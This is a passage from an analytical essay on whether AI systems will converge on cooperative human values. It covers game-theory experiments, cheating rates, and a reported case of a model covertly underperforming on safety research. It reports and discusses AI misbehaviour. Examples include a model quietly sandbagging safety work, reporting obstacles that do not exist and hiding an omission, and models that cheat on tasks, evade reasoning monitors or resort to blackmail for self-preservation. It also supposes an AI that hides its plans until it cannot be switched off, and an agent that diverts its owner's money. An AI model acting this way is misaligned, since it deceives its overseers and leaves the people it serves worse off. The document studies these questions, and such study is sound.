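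Dung thinks current training methods support the orthogonality thesis. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward and the system learns to get more of it. They can train a system to collect almost any reward, including a pointless one. In 2016, for example, OpenAI trained an AI on a boat-racing game, and it learned to go round in circles collecting points without finishing the race. But Dung leaves open whether developers could use almost any reward to train the much broader abilities of a superintelligence. If only some rewards could produce those abilities, a superintelligence's possible goals would be limited too.

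Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal are possible, both in theory and in the physical world. Like Bostrom's version of the thesis, this is a claim about what is possible, not which AIs companies will build.

### How widely reflection might converge

Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with a way of comparing these positions, which treats an AI's goals as a point that moves as the AI reflects and may come to rest. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point could come to rest almost anywhere. If there is one moral truth that every intelligent agent finds and obeys, all AIs end up in the same place. There might also be a handful of resting places, or some AIs might keep changing their goals forever.

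If an AI's values could settle into any of a handful of stable sets, its starting values would affect which set it reached, and a small initial difference could lead to a very different result. Developers wouldn't have to specify human values exactly, but they would have to give the AI starting values that led to a good set. That would make alignment easier without making AI safe by default.

Human moral views probably converge to some extent. Curry found that people in very different societies approve of much the same cooperative behaviour, and most countries have come to condemn slavery. But people who study morality for a living still disagree. In the same 2020 survey, philosophers split roughly into thirds among theories that judge actions by their results, by duties and by the character they express. Nearly all of them would condemn torturing someone for fun, so they may agree much more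 on cases than on theory.

The claim that all evolved social creatures would converge on the same values is harder to defend. Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Bees are highly cooperative, so cooperation alone doesn't determine which values a species will have. The philosopher Sharon Street similarly argues that creatures with a different evolutionary history would have different values. She concludes that moral truths depend on the attitudes of those who make moral judgements. If so, intelligent bees and intelligent people could each reflect perfectly and still disagree.

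Convergence among all possible minds would have to include AIs that never evolved in a society, and human history provides very little evidence about them. But some AIs may have a good deal in common with us because people train them, so convergence might extend to those AIs even if not to every mind.

### Whose moral judgement to trust

If a superintelligence disagreed with nearly everyone about right and wrong, people would need some way to tell whether it understood morality better than they did or was mistaken. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss evolutionary debunking arguments, which bear on this question. Suppose you learn that someone once gave you a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Your belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that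 natural selection undermines our moral beliefs in a similar way, because it favoured beliefs that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not they were true.

An AI's moral views come from people, through the text it reads and the answers its trainers reward. It therefore in effect inherits the biases that evolution gave people, even though it might seem more trustworthy because it has no ancestors who needed to favour their own relatives or species. The company that trained it may also have had commercial reasons for preferring some answers. Dale and Saad point out that the AI could notice this and start to distrust its values, like a child from a strict religious family who learns how her parents came by their beliefs.

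An AI could well judge better than people when a moral dispute depends on facts or consistency, such as whether fish feel pain, but it has no clear advantage when the dispute is about what matters in the first place. If debunking arguments undermine all our moral beliefs, they undermine the AI's too, and greater intelligence won't make an unreliable starting point reliable.

Dale and Saad would rather have AIs that change their values too little than too much, because a mistaken change could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while a correct one wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe. For instance, an AI might learn to reject prejudice in favour of one's own species because that prejudice grew out of tribal instincts. It might then reject people's special concern for friends and family on the same grounds.

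One proposal is to give power to a "parliament" of AIs with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. One could test this by telling three copies of GPT-4 that they may kill a person (in fact imaginary) in return for a slightly larger budget, and seeing whether any votes no. The vote might catch an error found in only one outlook, but it would be less useful against an error that all three copies had learned from the same data.

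### A benevolent AI that judges human rule harmful

Suppose that all four premises are true and an AI cares about people. It sees that they start wars and that more than a million of them die in road crashes every year, and it judges, perhaps correctly, that they would live longer and happier lives if it governed them. If it expected people to switch it off before it could help, it would have a moral reason to hide its plans until nobody could stop it, which would be deceptive alignment.

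On a smaller scale, the purchasing agent might realise that the furniture maker's money would save lives if spent on mosquito nets. It would then stop buying timber and send the money abroad. The agent would be stealing from her, even though many people would be better off.

The most extreme possibility is that a world without humans would be morally best. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments for this view, and that a superintelligence might come to hold it, though human extinction would perhaps not require harming anyone. They don't advocate extinction themselves. Bostrom once suggested a compromise in case pleasure is the only good. People could keep the Milky Way, and AIs could turn almost everything else within reach into hedonium. But an AI that believed only pleasure mattered would have no moral reason to leave us a whole galaxy.

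An AI's concern for people is not enough to keep them in control. The AI would also have to believe that people are entitled to govern themselves even when they do it badly, and give that belief enough weight to let them switch the AI off. Doubt about its own moral views might have the same result, because an AI that thought it could be wrong would have reason to let people correct it. That reason would weaken as the AI became more confident, and a superintelligence might be very confident.

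## What present AI systems show about cooperation and values

Developers first train a language model to predict text, most of which people wrote. To predict how a letter of apology or a quarrel between neighbours continues, a model has to learn a lot about what people owe one another and how they react when somebody cheats them. Some optimists conclude that AIs can learn cooperative values from humans without having to evolve in a society as humans did.

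Human writing also records frauds and massacres. A model that can convincingly continue a swindler's letter must have learned something about how swindlers think. Human text therefore teaches a model to play many characters, and developers then reward the answers they like until it mostly plays a helpful one. The optimistic case depends on the model keeping that helpful character in new situations or when it has more power.

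### Human faults or alien drives

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the cooperative behavior of present AI systems will last. They list six cases in their online supplement. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, and several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a scenario Anthropic invented. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks, Grok called itself MechaHitler, and an update made ChatGPT extremely flattering. Chatbots also drove some users to delusion and suicide. They conclude that AIs steer "in alien directions that only mostly coincide with helpfulness".

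Barnett and colleagues instead think the same cases fit a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives, because people also blackmail, cheat, flatter and kill to save themselves, and some, like Hitler, are violently antisemitic. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that most chatbots, like most people, are not wildly antisemitic.

The two sides also disagree about what training does. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to evolution, which produced an unpredictable taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing a creature learns during its life, while training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think upbringing is a closer comparison. A child whose whole culture considers lending at interest immoral will very probably grow up to agree. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can predict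 what training will produce. But children start with human drives, and plenty of people secretly do what they were brought up to condemn.

Calling the misbehaviour human also explains little. A language model learned nearly everything it can do from human text, so almost anything it does will resemble something a person has done, whatever the cause. This makes the theory that models have human drives nearly as hard to refute as its rival. Even if the theory is right, human drives would not make a very powerful AI safe, because people with unchecked power have often abused it.

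### The colleague who brings cookies

Barnett and colleagues' larger objection is that no evidence could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's view. When an AI behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that its developers trained it to sound friendly, and that many goals could lead an AI to act nicely for now. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. She might be generous or she might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes the second possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

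The bare possibility that an AI is only pretending to be cooperative is not a reason to believe that it is. But we trust a colleague's baking because people have eaten such food for generations and almost nobody has died from it, and there is no comparable record for AIs that could kill people and get away with it. The colleague's employer also hasn't selected her for looking generous. If the firm had fired everyone who failed to bring cookies, the cookies would be much weaker evidence of kindness, and training selects AIs for looking cooperative in a similar way.

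Both theories predict that present AIs will ordinarily be friendly, so their friendliness doesn't favor either one. Barnett and colleagues say that alien motives would most naturally produce AIs that get caught plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. But Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI has reason to attack only once it can win, so they would expect little open plotting yet. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't settle the matter either. Eight months earlier, Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, in which an AI cheats the measure of success, as one of the most plausible future risks. The agents broke in to learn how OpenAI was grading them, which supports that prediction. But the agents also went to lengths that nobody intended, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect.

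Trends across model versions are more useful for judging which view is right. If Barnett and colleagues are right, developers should be able to make each fault rarer by patching it, and any new faults should be mild or easy to notice, whereas if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, patching the visible faults should leave others that are harder to see. It would also help to compare how a model behaves when it thinks it is being watched with how it behaves when it has good reason to think it isn't, or to find an aim inside it that it never mentions.

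Yudkowsky and Soares treat bad behaviour by AI systems as revealing and good behaviour as uninformative, which seems to make their view impossible to refute. This is partly justified because developers train against bad behaviour, so whatever survives that training is informative. But they should say in advance how much good behaviour, and under what conditions, would change their minds.

### Sharing games

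Experiments with games produce numbers that both sides have to explain. In a public-goods game, each player decides whether to put money into a shared pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) doubled the pot and divided it among four players. Each dollar contributed therefore returned two dollars to the group but only 50 cents to the player who gave it. This meant each player earned more by keeping the money, even though the group earned the most when everyone contributed.

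They compared models that answer immediately with "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps first. Each model played each game 100 times. The table shows how often it cooperated, with the prisoner's dilemma alongside:

| Developer and models | Public goods, no reasoning | Public goods, reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, no reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
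| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96% | 20% | 95% | 16% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 100% | 2% | 96% | 3% |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking) | 99% | 93% | 100% | 96% |

Li and Shirado's results suggest that thinking harder does not make AIs more cooperative. When they had GPT-4o work through the public-goods game in 15 steps, its cooperation fell from 96% to 33%. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial they ended with a reminder to "ensure self-interest", so some of the drop may come from turning the question into a calculation of personal gain.

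Reasoning models also did badly when grouped together. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 did better than its partners by free-riding on their contributions, and the partners gradually contributed less. o1 was also less willing to pay to punish someone who had treated a third player badly, doing so in 59% of trials, compared with 98% for GPT-4o. Millidge thinks anger at cheats helps hold societies together, and o1 showed less of whatever plays the role of that anger in GPT-4o.

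Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar but less consistent pattern. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a game in which each received 20 tokens per round and could contribute to a shared pot that grew by 60%. Each round, they chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group whose members could not. Agents running Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't reason before answering, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as the 18.3 that people contributed in the original human experiment. Agents running the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

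Another of the paper's reasoning models, o3-mini, contributed more when set to reason more: 9.3 tokens at the low setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the paper's title suggests that more reasoning means less cooperation. Its agents earned least at the high setting, about 37 tokens a round. That was less than the 40 they would have got if nobody had contributed, because punishments cost them more than cooperation earned. Models that don't reason also have problems. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues mention an earlier experiment, GovSim, in which smaller models used up a shared resource despite good intentions.

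### Newer models

In the largest study of later models, a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or ability to reason did. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games and recorded almost 827,000 decisions. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play a prisoner's dilemma once.

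Cooperation also changed a lot between model generations, falling from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models and rising from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. These extremes exaggerate the differences between companies, because GPT-5 Nano is a very small model and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Still, a business owner who upgraded her purchasing agent might find that it treated her suppliers quite differently.

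The same models had similar strategic skills, such as coordinating with a partner or predicting what an opponent would do, but very different dispositions to cooperate. We would expect this if at least a mild form of the orthogonality thesis were true, and it is some evidence against the view that cooperation comes with intelligence.

Institutions can make up for some of this. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models in four games that reward selfishness. When the models played once with no further rules, they all behaved selfishly, whether or not they reasoned first. They had been told to pursue their own gain, so this mostly shows that they followed instructions. Tewolde and colleagues then tried four remedies: repeated play, reputations, contracts that rewarded players for cooperating, and a mediator to which players could delegate their decision. Contracts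 and mediators worked best. Repeated play worked much less well when partners kept changing.

The researchers also simulated a population in which the more successful agents spread. This selection made cooperation more common under the four remedies, as Millidge would hope. But the agents mostly cited their own payoffs to explain their choices. The experiment is therefore good evidence for Salib and Goldstein's view that contracts can get selfish AIs to cooperate, but hardly any evidence that AIs acquire cooperative values. The experiment also enforced every contract, whereas a powerful AI might be able to ignore a court.

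Memory, another of Millidge's conditions, can reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama-4-Scout cooperated about 10% of the time in a trust game when shown no past rounds, 54% when shown one, and 10% again when shown 80. The effect varies between models and games. Llama-3.3-70B contributed almost every time in a public-goods game, however much history it was shown.

It is also hard to infer values from any of these games because a model may treat them as an exam. Textbooks give selfishness as the right answer in a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that recent reasoning models cooperated almost every time in a "harmony game", where cooperating is also best for the player. Older models without reasoning were worse at distinguishing between games with different incentives. Some of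 the selfishness of reasoning models may therefore reflect skill at game theory. It still harms whoever loses by it, but it doesn't show that the models would betray a person for gain.

### Whether models' preferences grow alike

Another approach is to ask models what they prefer. *Utility Engineering* (2025) gave models many choices between possible states of the world and tested whether their answers fitted a single consistent ranking. More capable models had more consistent preferences, and their preferences were also more similar to one another.

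This could mean that intelligent minds converge on the same values. Another possible explanation is that the models were trained on much the same text in similar ways. Affonso's results make the second explanation more plausible, because cooperation varied so much when developers trained their models differently. Preferences can also be consistent and widely shared without being good. The paper itself warns against putting off the question of which values AIs should have.

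### How often models cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker of AI risks on December 1, 2026. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for the tracker's tests itself and controls what it publishes, though it also does private testing for AI laboratories. One of the tests gives AI agents 25 scenarios in which they could get a good score without doing the task.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that cheating rates varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places in the tracker's ranking.

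All these companies use broadly similar methods and start from largely the same human writing. If that writing reliably produced honest agents, cheating rates should be low and close together. Whether models are literally "safe by default" has no single answer here, because a model's honesty depends heavily on what its developer did after teaching it to predict text. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, says a company that hosts a freely downloadable model wants to know that the model has reasonable alignment built in, but several such models were among the worst for cheating.

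The results better support the case if "default" includes ordinary commercial effort. Customers don't want software that only looks finished, so developers have a business reason to stop their models from cheating, and OpenAI and Anthropic have largely done so. But Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also available despite their higher cheating rates, so developers could still sell models without bringing those rates down. OpenAI and Anthropic also have safety teams, so commercial pressure may not explain all of their success.

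Even an agent with the lowest cheating rate can become likely to cheat over many tasks. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's advice that developers should aim for almost 0%, because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. If the furniture maker's agent had 100 such chances and a 0.8% probability of cheating on each, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

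A model that rarely cheats in one set of tests may still cheat in another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments on how cheating spreads between agents, but it did in Gray Swan's. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its tests of ability. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models the institute examined tried to get round the rules in its hacking exercises.

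### A model with misgivings

On November 4, 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra had been doing worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. In August, its researchers had noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One project to measure sabotage by AI models stalled for days until the researcher switched models.

OpenAI then built pairs of programming tasks with the same underlying code, changing only the names, comments and documents so that one task looked like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 16% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task looked like capabilities research, and about 10% when it looked like safety research. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

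The explanation seems to involve Astra's ethical doubts. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news article, reports that the gap was still 5 percentage points after OpenAI removed the runs in which Astra openly refused, and 4.7 points after it also removed those in which Astra decided in its written reasoning to hold back help. The gap fell to 0.75 points when OpenAI removed every run whose reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. The doubts may not have caused the poor work, since the tasks that raised them may have differed in other ways. But telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, which also suggests excessive caution.

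Much of the work looked unsavoury. For example, safety researchers train models to evade monitors so that they can build better monitors. In one case, Astra left a grading model's reasoning out of data a researcher had asked for and decided not to mention the omission. Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to secretly withhold help in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests from OpenAI's staff. The true rates may be higher, because Astra usually didn't write such decisions down.

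Suppose the furniture maker asks her agent to find out whether a burglar could get past the warehouse alarm. The agent thinks burglary is wrong, so it checks two of the ten doors and reports that the test is complete. She now trusts an alarm that may not work, which leaves her worse off than if the agent had refused.

The Astra case is somewhat encouraging for people who hope that AIs will absorb human values. Nobody told Astra to object to this research, yet something like a scruple seems to have changed what it did. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon said the behaviour looked more like discomfort with training other models to misbehave than a grand scheme. OpenAI found no evidence in Astra's reasoning that it was strategically obstructing safety research, but couldn't rule out motives that Astra never wrote down.

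Pessimists have the stronger argument in this exchange, because Astra deceived its supervisors about research meant to keep AI under control, apparently for moral reasons. This is a minor version of the scenario in which a benevolent AI hides its plans because it thinks it knows better. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Neel Nanda, who thinks an aligned model would just say it didn't want to help. Soares called the finding the sort of surprise that shows developers don't know what is going on inside their models.

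Barnett and colleagues could fairly say that many employees quietly neglect work they dislike, and that OpenAI noticed the problem in its model and is trying to fix it. But the fault was new and harder to see than a refusal, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. It also grew from almost nothing during reinforcement learning. One of the automatic graders scored quietly doing less above both refusing and doing the full job, although OpenAI couldn't establish that this was the cause. Training that teaches a model to hide its reluctance is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares warned about.

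OpenAI's model is not the only one with this problem. Anthropic has tested models in a fictional alignment project at an AI company and studied cases in which a model secretly changed the work instead of refusing. Several other models intervened without permission but admitted it, which at least gives people a chance to object.

### Behaviour with nobody watching

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares a deceptive AI to a share trader who breaks the law and hides it, so that he looks as law-abiding as an honest trader and more successful. Working with Apollo Research, which tests AIs for deception, OpenAI trained its model o3 to reason about rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% of tests to 0.4%, but OpenAI warned that the drop might partly reflect the model getting better at recognising tests.

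Passing tests is weaker evidence that an AI is honest if a deceptive AI would often recognise them. Suppose an honest AI passes every test, while a deceptive one passes every test it recognises and fails 5% of the rest. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI is deceptive, and then sees it pass 100 independent tests, should lower that estimate to about 0.07% if a deceptive AI would recognise none of them. If it would recognise nine in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 6%. If it would recognise all of them, the estimate should stay at 10%, however many tests the AI passes.

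Recent models are becoming harder to check. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions, but also that such models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, at least when told to. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, at 0.8%, but showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, as Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. The 0.8% may be its true rate of cheating, but the test alone can't establish that. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has warned that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment", according to Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*.

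Failures are easier to interpret than successes. A model that cheats in half its runs while its developer is trying to sell it is not reliably honest. Records of everyday use are also more informative than staged tests, because the model has less reason to suspect it is being tested. Researchers noticed Astra's poor work, for example, because their own projects were going badly. But people can still retrain a model or switch it off during everyday use, and no safe experiment can give an AI a real chance to escape human control.

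The last round of a repeated game tests, on a very small scale, whether a player will cooperate when nobody can retaliate afterwards. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time at the start and more than half the time through the ninth round, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, where people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time. Both models mostly cooperated in the first nine rounds, so those rounds alone would not have shown this difference.

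In the prisoner's dilemma Affonso used, a model gained two points by betraying a cooperative partner in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, though it may just not be inclined to work backwards from the end of the game. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* likewise reports that Claude 4.6 kept cooperating with generous partners to the end, while GPT-5.2 reliably betrayed them.
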